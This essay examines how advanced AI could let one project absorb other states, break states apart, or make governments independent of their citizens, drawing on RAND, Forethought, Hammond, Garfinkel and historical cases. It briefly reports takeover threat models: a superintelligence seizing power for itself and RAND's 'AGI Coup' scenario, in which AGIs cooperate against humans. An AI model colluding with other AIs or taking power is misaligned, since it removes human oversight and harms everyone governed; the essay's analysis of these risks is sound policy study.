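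Forethought says this depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid improvement lasts, and how much of it the project can manage without outsiders. It claims only that present evidence can't rule out an intelligence explosion that is very fast, long and concentrated.

The faster AI improves, the more a given head start matters. If two projects are on the same path and one is three months ahead, the leader's AI is about 19% more capable when AI ability doubles every year. It is eight times as capable when ability doubles every month, and about 8,000 times as capable when ability doubles every week, because three months contain thirteen weeks.

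But the second project is still only three months behind. If progress stalls, it catches up three months later unless the leader has stopped it by then. The leader therefore has three months to turn better AI into soldiers, weapons or political control, or at least into a way of disabling its rival, so the length of the explosion matters as well as its speed.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) uses the term "dominance doctrine" for the belief that the first to build superintelligence will overpower everyone else. The doctrine's supporters expect the leader's advantage to keep growing once AI does most AI research, because each generation of AI helps to design the next. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive. The doctrine assumes that developers can control the superintelligence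 they build. People who expect equally fast progress, but don't expect developers to keep control, think a superintelligence would take power for itself.

### Companies, governments and consortia

According to Forethought, a private company is the least likely kind of project to become a world government. The company's own government starts with far more force, can monitor it, and can take it over, or threaten to, once its power becomes obvious. The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June 2026 suggests that governments are willing to intervene, at least over models already on sale.

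A government-led project has no such authority above it. Other countries could still demand a copy of the model by threatening war or refusing to sell parts that chip factories need. These threats would work less well against a consortium of governments, which would have more force and fewer enemies outside it, and might include the whole chip supply chain.

The argument therefore allows for some states surviving. If the American government ran the project, the United States would survive and other states would lose their independence in practice, if not formally. If a consortium ran it, the members would survive as partners in a larger body. Forethought prefers a consortium of democracies, with an interim agreement that members would renegotiate after some years. It wants each member to have a fixed share of the votes, weighted by size. A country could seize control of a one-person-one-vote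 system by creating digital citizens, and a one-country-one-vote system would give each of about a hundred small countries at least a hundred times as many votes per person as the United States.

Forethought wants countries outside the consortium to get large benefits and credible assurances that the consortium would respect their sovereignty, partly because governments that expected to be taken over might steal the models, cut corners on safety or bomb the data centres. Those assurances would be hard to make credible, because once the consortium could disarm everyone else, nobody could punish it for breaking its word.

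### What rivals could do

Rivals would probably act before one state reached superintelligence. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* argues that if China were about to get there first, the United States might threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres, and that Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin would do much the same to the United States. It predicts that these threats would lead to mutual deterrence, as the nuclear rivalry did.

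Sabotage helps only if rivals notice in time and can do enough damage. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, propose a less drastic way to deter conflict. Drawing on what kept the Cold War stable, they want to make the AI industry more resilient. They think the race is dangerous largely because states expect the winner's advantage to be overwhelming and permanent.

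A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI argues that who builds AGI first matters less than whether AGI breaks nuclear deterrence, for instance by disabling another country's arsenal. Aschenbrenner thinks AGI could do this with sensors that find the weapons and billions of small drones that destroy them. Russia has about 1,700 long-range warheads ready to use, so even an attack that destroyed 99% of them would leave 17. The attacker's defences would then have to stop nearly all of these. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for each missile, but the factories would take time to build, and Russia could see them going up.

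Control of chips gives some smaller countries influence too. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all of the machines that print their finest patterns. Cutting off supplies would hurt a project that needed millions of new chips, but would do much less harm to one that was improving its software on chips it already had. How effective this threat is therefore depends on how far AI can improve on a fixed stock of chips, which is also where Assadi disagreed with people who expect a software explosion.

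### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* reports that officials and experts often compare superintelligence with the atomic bomb, but it questions how well the comparison fits. The American nuclear monopoly is the closest historical parallel to one project getting a decisive weapon first. It lasted from July 1945, when the United States tested its first bomb, until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one.

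Some people wanted the United States to use its four years as the only nuclear power to create a world government. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war if it refused to join one. In June 1946, the American government proposed the Baruch Plan, which was much more limited. An international authority would control dangerous nuclear work everywhere, and no great power could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan failed.

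The atomic monopoly did not even give the United States its way in Europe. Communists took over Czechoslovakia in February 1948 with Soviet backing, and Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin that June. The Americans supplied the city by air for almost a year instead of trying to force their way in by land.

One reason for this caution was that the United States had only about nine atomic bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948. In May 1949 a committee of officers under the air force general Hubert Harmon concluded that a planned attack with 133 bombs would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30–40%, but would not by itself make the country surrender or seriously slow its army's advance into western Europe. Americans also had little wish to conquer anyone. Their armed forces shrank from about twelve million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947.

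The United States never had a decisive strategic advantage, even when it alone had the atomic bomb. An AI project could be in the same position if it had the best AI but few robots, factories or soldiers for the AI to direct. Unlike a bomb, however, an AGI could design a better version of itself and run the plants that make its hardware, so its owner might get past the shortage much sooner.

American restraint during the US nuclear monopoly is weaker evidence. It shows that a government that alone has a new weapon may not try to rule the world, but this is a single case, a democracy at the end of a long war. The leaders of an AI project might also be more tempted if they thought they could conquer without bloodshed.

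### Herz changes his mind

In 1957 the political scientist John Herz argued in *Rise and Demise of the Territorial State* that nuclear weapons had ended the kind of state that had dominated since the seventeenth century. He thought that people in the long run obey whoever can protect them. Once gunpowder had made castles useless, people obeyed larger states, whose fortified frontiers worked like a hard shell around the whole territory. Blockade, propaganda and bombers had since weakened the shell, and nuclear weapons could go straight through it, so even the strongest state could no longer keep its people safe.

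Over the next eleven years, membership of the United Nations rose from 82 states to 126. In 1968 Herz revised his view in *The Territorial State Revisited*, now thinking that territory was regaining its importance. Nuclear weapons were so destructive that their owners hardly dared to use them, which left frontiers more secure than he had expected. People in former colonies wanted states of their own, and guerrilla wars had shown how hard it was to hold down a population that saw its government as legitimate.

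Herz was right about what nuclear weapons could do. But he underestimated how much people would value a state that could not physically protect them, and he overestimated how useful the weapons would be for governing anyone. Neither point is as reassuring about AI. A superintelligence could help occupy a country as well as defeat it, because robots could patrol the streets and software could read everyone's messages. Guerrillas would find such an occupier much harder to fight than conscripts were.

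### Private replacements for government

The economist Samuel Hammond worries about governments becoming too weak. His essay series *AI and Leviathan* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) starts from Ronald Coase's theory of why companies exist. Buying a service from outsiders means finding them, agreeing terms and checking their work, and economists call these costs transaction costs. When they are high, it is cheaper to hire and manage staff. Hammond thinks governments exist for similar reasons. Everyone who breathes dirty air could in principle bargain with every polluter, but it is far cheaper to have one government tax all the polluters.

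AI could find private providers, bargain with them and check their work for almost nothing. Suppose 1,000 households share a public security service that costs $60,000 a year to run plus $40 for each household, so each pays $100. A private firm would charge $90, but choosing the firm and checking its work costs a household another $40, so nobody switches. If AI cuts that $40 to $5, the private service costs $95 in total. If 300 households then switch and stop paying for the public service, each of the remaining 700 must pay about $126, and many more will want to leave.

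The spiral starts only if households can stop paying for public services they no longer use, which governments usually don't allow. Parents who send their children to private schools, for example, still pay taxes for public ones. Hammond's argument therefore works only if governments also lose their ability to collect taxes and enforce rules.

The third part of *AI and Leviathan* describes how that could happen. Cheap AI lawyers file so many lawsuits that courts can't keep up, and regulators are overwhelmed like a website flooded with requests. Businesses take their disputes to private AI arbitrators, which can read all the evidence and rule in an afternoon. Income shifts from wages to capital, AI accountants hide it in complicated partnerships, and tax revenue falls. Consumers rely on insurers and online platforms, rather than inspectors, to tell them whether food and workplaces are safe.

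Governments could use AI too, but Hammond expects companies to adopt it much faster. Constitutional rights also restrict liberal governments more than private bodies. If AI could reliably detect lies from a person's face, an American court still could not force a defendant to take the test, but an employer could run it secretly on a video call.

In September 2023, Hammond speculated about what would happen if the American government hardly changed. In his scenario, institutions from the 1930s and 1960s begin to break down in 2032–35, neighbourhoods run their own drones and facial recognition in the late 2030s, and in the 2040s the United States is a failed state apart from a scattering of self-governing cities. That is about ten years from the first breakdowns to state failure, so it only just counts as rapid. Hammond expects countries with more trusted governments to reform in time, and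 he discussed Estonia's digital government as a model in an interview on Forethought's podcast in February 2026.

He uses ride-hailing as a small-scale example of the process. Taxis' share of taxi and ride-hailing trips in New York fell from about 90% to about 10% in five years, which he describes as a shift in governance from a public commission to private platforms. But the same commission still licenses Uber's drivers and their cars, and in 2018 the city capped the number of cars and set minimum pay for drivers.

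Some of the history Hammond cites suggests that technology can also strengthen states. The economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso studied the spread of railways and telegraphs across the United States between 1817 and 1905. As politicians became able to monitor officials far from Washington, the federal bureaucracy grew. Hammond accepts that AI could have the same effect, and warns that governments will be tempted to clamp down once they see AI as a threat to their sovereignty. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier 2025), which he later wrote with Justin Bullock and Seb Krier, argues that AGI could push free societies towards either a "despotic Leviathan", which watches and controls everyone, or an "absent Leviathan", which has lost its legitimacy to private groups with AGI.

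In Hammond's forecast of a failed America, cities reincorporate as company towns, raise money from land rents, scan every car at checkpoints and test their waste water for engineered germs. By Weber's definition, these cities would be small states. Hammond also expects strong states to conquer their failed neighbours. Elsewhere in the series, he argues that, without dramatic technological change, competing private jurisdictions would soon merge back into centralised governments.

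### Two forecasts from the 1990s

Predictions that technology will dissolve states are old enough to check. In *The Sovereign Individual* (1997), the investment writer James Dale Davidson and the former *Times* editor William Rees-Mogg based theirs on how technology changes violence. They argued that gunpowder had favoured large states because large armies won, and that computers would favour individuals because encryption would let them put their wealth where no government could seize it. The most productive people would keep their money in encrypted digital cash and choose among governments as customers do, and nation states would lose the taxes that held them together.

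Davidson and Rees-Mogg were right about digital cash, which arrived in 2009 as Bitcoin, but wrong about taxes. Tax revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, averaged about a third of GDP when they wrote and had reached 34% by 2024. More than a hundred governments, including Switzerland's, now automatically send one another details of foreigners' bank accounts. Companies that could move abroad did benefit, since the average corporate tax rate in the OECD fell from about 32% in 2000 to about 24%. Governments made up for this partly by taxing consumption and wages, which can't move abroad as easily.

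Borders did not fade either. The world had about fifteen border walls and fences at the end of the Cold War and has more than seventy now. New states have appeared since 1997, including East Timor, Montenegro and South Sudan, but they came out of nationalist movements and wars, and none was founded by a rich individual.

John Perry Barlow, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, published *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* on 8 February 1996, the day President Clinton signed a law restricting indecent material online. "You have no sovereignty where we gather," Barlow told the governments of the industrial world. He thought they could not rule a place with no bodies to arrest and no territory to occupy.

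The Supreme Court struck down the indecency rules the following year, so Americans owed much of their freedom online to a state institution applying the constitution. Governments elsewhere could control the internet because it runs through cables and data centres owned by companies whose staff the police can visit. China blocks foreign sites at its borders, and the campaign group Access Now counted 296 deliberate internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024.

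These failures count against Hammond's forecast, which relies on some of the same ideas. Frontier AI also needs even larger data centres than the internet does, and these are easy to find and cut off from the power grid. But governments took about two decades to catch up with offshore accounts. If AI put the same pressure on tax collection within two or three years, some governments might run out of money before they adapted.

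### Concentrated or widespread

Absorption requires one project to stay well ahead of everyone else, while break-up requires AI to become so cheap and widespread that companies, neighbourhoods and criminals can all use it against governments or in place of them. These conditions can't both hold at once, but one outcome could follow the other, as in Hammond's story, where states fall apart and stronger neighbours then take them over.

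A world government and private challenges to states are alternative routes, so someone who gives each a 10% chance can add them to get 20%. But the same news should not raise both numbers. If small companies start matching the leading models within weeks, a world government becomes less likely and private challenges to states become more likely. Effective limits on who can buy advanced chips would have the opposite effect. Bostrom noted in 2005 that wider use of encryption might also make it harder to form singletons that depend on strong central control.

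*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues 2025), a RAND report, sets out eight scenarios that differ mainly in how centralized AGI development is. Four assume that many actors develop AGI, and four that one leads. The researchers revised the scenarios after interviewing 26 experts on AI and geopolitics.

| Scenario | Who has AGI | Main assumption | What happens to states |
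|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Several countries | The United States and its allies keep chips from rivals, and defence keeps up with attack | The allies pull ahead |
| Cold War 2 | The United States and China | AGI stays expensive | The two compete on roughly equal terms |
| The Wild Frontier | Almost anyone | AGI is cheap, and controls on chips and models fail | States weaken as companies and armed groups gain power |
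| The Corked Bottle | A few countries, in secret | An early accident leads to a treaty | Rivals slow down but cheat |
| The New '90s | The United States | Other countries are more than a year behind | The United States dominates |
| Authoritarian Advantage | China leads in using it | AGI suits centralised rule | China gains influence as America turns inward |
| The AGI Coup | A few companies, until they lose control | AGIs cooperate against humans | An alliance of AGIs dominates |
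| Mushroom Cloud Computing | Nobody yet | China fears falling behind for good | The two countries may go to war |

Pavel and colleagues chose these scenarios for their impact and do not present them as the most likely, so the table doesn't show how probable each outcome is. Still, few of the scenarios end any states. Only in the AGI Coup could something overthrow governments generally, and there the new rulers are AIs. The Wild Frontier comes closest to Hammond's forecast, but its states are overstretched rather than gone. None of the eight produces a human world government, not even the New '90s, in which the United States is more than a year ahead and decides who else gets to use AGI.

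That difference from Forethought's scenario is partly about the speed of AI progress. If AI ability doubles every year, a one-year lead makes the leader's AI twice as good as its closest rival's, which might well lead to something like the 1990s. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes the leader's AI about 4,000 times as good. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) has since examined when an early lead would last, separating temporary gains from advantages that reinforce themselves.

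RAND's researchers have also changed their emphasis on whether anyone can keep AI concentrated. *How Might AI Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations?* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues 2023) argued that AI lacked the chokepoints that help governments stop the spread of nuclear weapons, because data and computing power were widely available. By 2025, Pavel and colleagues described export controls on advanced chips as one of the main ways a government could influence how many actors develop AGI. If the 2023 view is right, governments have little chance of preventing the Wild Frontier once AGI is cheap to build. Under the later view, governments have more control over AI, but one government also has a better chance of controlling the others.

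### From AGI to power

Both routes also assume that people can quickly turn AI's abilities into power over others. Jacob Stokes questions this in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Stokes argues that a state with AGI would still have to apply it to particular tasks, at a lower cost than other ways of doing them, and that this may sometimes be unworkable. For example, an AGI might design a better submarine, but a shipyard would still have to build it.

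Stokes lists five ways AGI could shift power between the United States and China: faster economic growth, influence over what people see and read, new weapons, loss of control over AI, and effects on domestic politics. The last two could easily hurt the country that developed AGI first. A country struggling with mass unemployment or a misbehaving AI might be unable to absorb another state.

The report then describes four phases, in which both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to get it, one has it, and finally both do. These phases may blur together, because AGI might arrive gradually or without outsiders noticing. That would make it harder for a rival to know when to threaten sabotage, and for the leader to know whether it was far enough ahead to risk a move against a nuclear power.

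In May 2026 the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. CNAS supports such talks, but it also recommends that the United States run an exercise on when and how it might stop China from developing AGI, and that it prepare to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. If Chinese planners think the same way, whichever country builds AGI first may have very little time to use its lead before the other copies the technology.

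## Could states survive in name but stop depending on their citizens?

A state can avoid conquest and break-up but stop serving its people. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and five co-authors describe how AI could bring this about without a coup, a war or an AI turning on its makers. In their scenario, governments and companies replace people with AI for ordinary reasons, such as saving money and keeping up with rivals. Parliaments still meet and citizens still vote, but leaders have less and less reason to care what voters want.

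### Taxpayers, soldiers, officials and willing subjects

Kulveit and his co-authors think people influence their state deliberately, by voting or protesting, and also by being useful, because a government that depends on taxes gains when its people are healthy, educated and employed. They argue that the effect of usefulness is easy to underrate because nobody has ever seen a state without it.

| What the state needs | How this protects people | What AI could change |
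|---|---|---|
| Tax revenue | Governments gain when people earn more | AI profits supply most of the revenue |
| Soldiers and police | They can refuse orders or let a revolt succeed | Machines patrol, watch and fight |
| Officials and judges | They use their own judgement and can object | AI drafts laws, decides cases and runs agencies |
| Willing subjects | No government can force everyone to obey at once | Surveillance makes constant enforcement cheap |

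A state that kept its human officials and soldiers could fall behind one that replaced them with AI. Rulers would also like AI officials, as long as they could control them, because AI officials don't take bribes or build up a following of their own.

Paying people an income would not restore their influence. If most citizens lived on payments from a government that taxed AI companies, the government would not need them.

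However, states have not always treated useful people well. Early states relied on farmers but, if Scott was right, walled some of them in. The shortage of workers after the Black Death helped workers only in western Europe. Being useful seems to help people mainly when they can leave, organise or refuse.

States also look after people they don't need. Most pensioners neither work nor fight, yet OECD countries spend about 8% of GDP on public pensions, partly because pensioners vote in large numbers. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on the legal identity of AI agents, replies that humans will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI, and the example of pensions supports this. But workers also support pensions because they expect to receive one themselves. In a fully automated economy, people who did no work would have no such allies and would have to rely on their votes alone.

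### States that live on oil

The closest existing cases are rentier states, which get much of their income from oil or minerals sold mostly abroad and little from taxing their own people. According to the theory, a government that doesn't need its citizens' money doesn't have to bargain with them for it. It can also use the income to buy the loyalty of the army and of powerful families.

In *The Oil Curse* (2012), Michael Ross found that oil states in the developing world were 50% more likely than other developing countries to have autocratic governments. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo had objected in 2011 that oil countries might have been autocratic anyway. They compared countries with their own past, in some cases as far back as 1800, and found no sign that relying more on oil or minerals made a country less democratic. Ross and Jørgen Andersen answered in 2014 that the effect appears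 only from the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies kept most of the profits, but that decade many governments took over their oil industries, which left rulers with more to spend.

When Norway found a large oilfield in 1969, it had had a parliament for 155 years, and women had been able to vote for 56. The country put the profits into a fund now worth about $2 trillion, or over $350,000 per person, and limits how much the government can spend from it each year. The fund pays for roughly a quarter of the budget. Norwegians still pay most of the rest through taxes, including a 25% sales tax, so their government depends on them much more than Qatar's does on Qataris.

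Botswana is a harder case for the theory, because it was poor and newly independent when prospectors found diamonds there in 1967. Diamonds came to provide about a third of government revenue, and the country has held regular elections throughout. In 2024 the party that had governed for 58 years lost, and the president conceded before officials had finished counting the votes.

Taxing citizens doesn't always lead to representation, either. Saudi Arabia introduced a 5% sales tax in 2018 and tripled it in 2020, but still has no elected national parliament. Perhaps a tax must take much more of people's income, or last much longer, before they can demand something in return.

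Rentier states don't necessarily neglect their citizens. Saudi Arabia and Oman provide free schooling and health care and employ many citizens in government jobs, so *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, is wrong to group them with Venezuela as countries where most citizens live in abject poverty. Equatorial Guinea fits that description better. Its income per person became one of the highest in Africa after oil production took off in the 1990s, but about 7% of its children still die before age five.

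*Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews research on why democracies arise and last, and suggests that Gulf-style autocracies could be the most stable kind of autocracy because they buy some of the popular support that democracies enjoy. But Gulf governments are generous mainly to citizens, who make up only about one in ten of Qatar's residents. The foreign workers who do most of the work have far fewer rights, and Qatar can send them home.

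Oil states still need some of their people. In the autumn of 1978, strikes by Iranian oil workers cut production by more than two-thirds within weeks, and the following February the army declared itself neutral and the Shah's government fell. A state that drew its revenue from AI and used machines to run its power plants and police its streets might not be vulnerable to strikes or to soldiers withdrawing their support. An automated state could therefore probably become more independent of its people than rentier states have been.

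### Who would collect the profits?

Most states have no leading AI company to tax. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a country that uses AI, and varies how much of the technology foreigners own. If domestic companies own the AI, as in the United States, the income stays in the country and the government has to decide how to share it. If foreigners own it, as in Britain, the income leaves as licence fees, which the government may struggle to tax.

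Suppose AI takes over work that used to pay £200 billion a year in wages, on which a government collected 30%, or £60 billion. If the whole amount becomes profit for domestic AI companies and the government taxes profits at 25%, it collects £50 billion and could fund itself from AI much as oil states do from oil. If foreigners own 90% of the technology and their share of the profit leaves untaxed, the government collects only £5 billion and would have little money to support millions of people.

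Ross and Andersen's finding suggests that a resource endangers democracy when the government gets hold of the profits, not merely because the resource exists. That is a problem for *Position*, which proposes that governments tax AI use before they lose any incentive to help their citizens. The tax would pay for that help, but a government that relied on it would have the kind of income that weakens the incentive. Norway's example suggests putting most of the money out of ministers' reach while voters still have the power to demand this.

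Taxes on AI use also have practical problems. Palmer Luckey, who founded the defence company Anduril, argues that they would mostly make foreign models more attractive and require governments to monitor how people use AI.

### Five thousand years of autocracy

In *Is democracy a fad?*, the AI governance researcher Garfinkel (2021) draws a similar worry from the history of states. Nearly all states were dictatorships for about five thousand years, and democracy became common only in the last two hundred. Many trends have lasted that long and then reversed. Small Greek states were close to democratic for a couple of centuries before they lost their democratic institutions, and witch-hunting spread across Europe in the sixteenth century and had almost vanished by the early eighteenth.

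Garfinkel combines this record with Acemoglu and Robinson's account of why rulers accept democracy. In their account, industry reduced what the rich stood to lose from democracy and made resisting it more dangerous. Before industry, the rich mostly owned land, which a government could easily break up and give to the poor. A car factory is much harder to divide, and its owner can threaten to build the next one elsewhere. Factory owners also gained from public schools because they needed educated workers. Refusing reform became riskier because people in cities could organise more easily and governments needed mass armies.

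Automation could undo both changes. Strikes and draft resistance would lose their force, and machines could put down protests. Educating people would no longer raise profits. Many people would live on welfare and might demand far more redistribution, which would also do less economic damage than it does now. Garfinkel compares the present to a valley between industrialisation and automation where conditions happen to suit democracy.

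He also gives two reasons why automation might help democracy. Machines could count votes and enforce the law in ways that are hard to tamper with, though a dictator could use the same methods. And if everyone became much richer, the rich might object less to redistribution. This second reason holds only if each doubling of wealth adds less satisfaction than the last. If each doubling added the same amount, losing half would hurt a billionaire as much as a millionaire.

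Garfinkel first estimated an 80% chance that a much smaller share of people would live under democracy in a thousand years, assuming that people still existed and governed themselves. He later lowered the estimate to 65% and called the number mostly made up. One reader objected that foraging bands probably made decisions by consensus for far longer than states have existed, which would make autocracy the exception. That is a fair point about human beings, but it is much weaker evidence about states, because a band of forty people has no army or tax office to capture.

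He was much more hopeful about the near future. He gave a 70% chance that the average country would be more democratic in 2050 than in 2021, and did not expect automation to do much damage for some time unless AI progress was very rapid. The AI Futures Project's 2026 forecasts describe progress that rapid, so his worries about the distant future may apply within a few years.

### Do democratic institutions hold themselves up?

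The most useful exchange in the comments on Garfinkel's essay was about whether democracy still needs the conditions that created it. One commenter argued that established democracies seem to resist coups well because becoming a democracy also changes people's habits and loyalties, the distribution of wealth and the role of the army. Garfinkel accepted that institutions tend to persist, but doubted that this could sustain democracy for centuries after its original causes had gone. He thought that most of what helps democracies emerge also helps them last. The commenter replied that some causes matter only at the start, especially those that persuade autocratic elites to give up power.

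Research that von Knebel cites partly supports each side. It found that richer countries are less likely to start sliding towards autocracy, but that wealth doesn't help once the slide has begun. Only about a fifth of democracies that started sliding avoided a breakdown. Those that slid were probably weaker to begin with, so a fifth is too low for countries such as Norway.

South Korea shows how much an established democracy can still depend on people refusing orders. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Enough members got inside to vote 190 to 0 against the declaration, and martial law ended after about six hours. A commander later testified that he had not carried out an order to drag the members out. The constitution worked partly because soldiers were reluctant to act against it.

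Robots would lack that reluctance unless someone built it into them. A manufacturer could train them to refuse illegal orders, but the protection would depend on who wrote their rules and who could change them.

*how democracy ends a review and reevaluation*, which discusses a book by the political scientist David Runciman, notes that even institutions that are probably harmful, such as the British House of Lords and the American electoral college, can last for a very long time. The review concludes that history shows democratic institutions to be robust in normal times but not in exceptional ones. An institution can also lose much of its power and still last. The House of Lords lost its veto over most laws in 1911 but still meets.

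### Rifles and drones

*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, a LessWrong essay from April 2026, emphasises weapons. On one familiar account, armoured horsemen favoured aristocracy because few people could afford the equipment and years of training. Guns let large numbers of ordinary men beat them, so rulers came to need ordinary men. The essay suggests that cheap smart weapons will probably reverse this. An unpopular government could produce them, robot soldiers might carry out orders that people would balk at, and finding and killing dissenters could become easy. Governments might then be able to ignore mass protests, though a single hacker could still do serious damage.

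The argument predates current drones. The Quartz article *drones are about to upheave society in a way we havent seen* argued that even Stalin and Mao had to win people over to keep power, and that armies of autonomous drones could remove that need once they cost less than infantry.

The timing is a problem for the part of the argument about guns. One reader pointed out that pikes, longbows and gunpowder had ended the dominance of mounted knights by about 1500, long before modern democracy. In between, kings used guns to build absolute monarchies. Von Knebel also reports little correlation between how heavily armed a population is and how democratic its government is. Libya had about 15 guns for every 100 people in 2007, but its rebels needed NATO air power to bring down Muammar Gaddafi in 2011.

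The evidence that mass armies spread the vote is stronger than the evidence that armed citizens did. According to von Knebel, most European countries passed their universal suffrage laws around major wars, when governments had to offer something to the people they were asking to fight. In 1971 the United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 while it was drafting 18-year-olds to fight in Vietnam. But New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, Finland in 1906 and Norway in 1913, all in peacetime and without expecting them to serve as soldiers. Military service was one of several routes to the vote, so democracy could survive even if states stopped needing their citizens as soldiers.

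Readers of the rifleman essay also argued about whether robots could keep a country under control. One thought that an occupier needs people to accept its authority, because a modern economy produces little for a ruler everybody resists. Another answered that a ruler who lived on mines and robot factories would need to protect only those. The first replied that no number of robots could protect a mine from a truly hostile population unless the ruler was willing to kill or expel everyone nearby.

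Angola suggests that a government can survive while controlling very little territory. During the civil war of 1975–2002, rebels held much of the countryside for long periods, but the government kept earning money from oilfields, most of them offshore, and eventually won. It needed hundreds of thousands of soldiers, including Cubans, to do so. Cheap robot soldiers would let more governments use that strategy. For now, people fly most of the drones in Ukraine and infantry still hold the ground, so both sides still need large numbers of soldiers.

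### Too strong and too weak

Bullock and colleagues argue that the danger of states becoming too weak is as real as the danger that surveillance and robot soldiers could make them too powerful. They use Acemoglu and Robinson's idea of a "narrow corridor", in which state and society are each strong enough to keep the other in check. They think this balance came from particular technologies and historical accidents and is not guaranteed to last.

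AGI could disrupt the relationship between states and their citizens in several ways. Software that replaces an official's discretion could make decisions more consistent, but it could also remove the person who might have noticed that a rule was producing a cruel result. Agencies could reorganise around a few large systems that outsiders find hard to question. AI could help citizens take part in making policy, or produce so many artificial submissions that officials stop reading them. People could also turn from public agencies to more capable private ones, as in Hammond's forecast of an American break-up.

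Bullock and his co-authors recommend keeping people in meaningful control of automated decisions and using technology that protects privacy. They also mention a trial that shows how slowly governments can change. A tax department used a model to identify fake firms, and inspectors confirmed that the firms didn't exist. But the department had no clear process for acting on the results, so its follow-up was late and inconsistent. Delays like this might protect citizens from an overpowerful state for a while, but they would also leave the state further behind private companies.

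A country with no AI industry could fail in both ways at once. If it rented AI police systems from abroad, its government might become too strong for its citizens to resist but too weak to refuse its supplier anything. For example, if its police had relied on the models that the US government made Anthropic withdraw in June 2026, they would have had no say in the withdrawal.

### Does this count as survival?

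A state that no longer needed its citizens would still count as surviving by most of the tests in use. It would keep its borders, its seat at the United Nations and control of its foreign policy, so Fazal would not count it as dead. It would also meet Weber's definition, perhaps better than any state does today, since cheap surveillance would make its monopoly on force more complete.

It seems too strict to say that a state survives in substance only if it still depends on its people. Qatar's government depends little on its citizens' taxes, but it makes the rules and commands force, and few people would call Qatar a state in name only. Kuwait is a more extreme case. After Iraq invaded in 1990, Kuwait's government operated from Saudi Arabia, using income from its foreign investments to support itself and send money to Kuwaitis abroad. It had lost its territory and most of its population,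 but foreign governments still dealt with it as Kuwait's government, and it returned in 1991.

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes together two changes that could happen separately. In the first, the government still makes the decisions but no longer needs the public, so its institutions survive in substance but lose their reason to serve citizens. In the second, ministers ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law means, until the ministers are only approving decisions they don't understand. The institutions then survive in name only, even if the AI systems treat everyone well.

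Rome went through something like the first change. When Augustus took control in 27 BC, he announced that he was restoring the republic, and he kept the Senate, the magistrates and the popular elections. In AD 14 his successor Tiberius moved the choice of magistrates from the people to the Senate. Emperors, or the rulers who succeeded them in the west, kept naming consuls until 541. Senators had good reasons to preserve a body that gave them rank and influence, but those reasons did not protect ordinary citizens' votes.

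Alexander's argument for continuity has the same gap. People who hold offices, shares and land want to keep them, which is a good reason to expect parliaments, companies and courts to outlast a rapid change, but not to expect those institutions to keep serving people who have nothing left to bargain with. Goldstein and Salib's defence of liberal institutions addresses whom the state should serve, but people in power may not agree with it.

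Someone could judge whether a state still depended on its citizens by checking whether its governments still lost elections and left office, as Botswana's did in 2024, and whether enough human soldiers and officials remained to force out a government that refused to leave. They would learn little from the state's constitution or flag.
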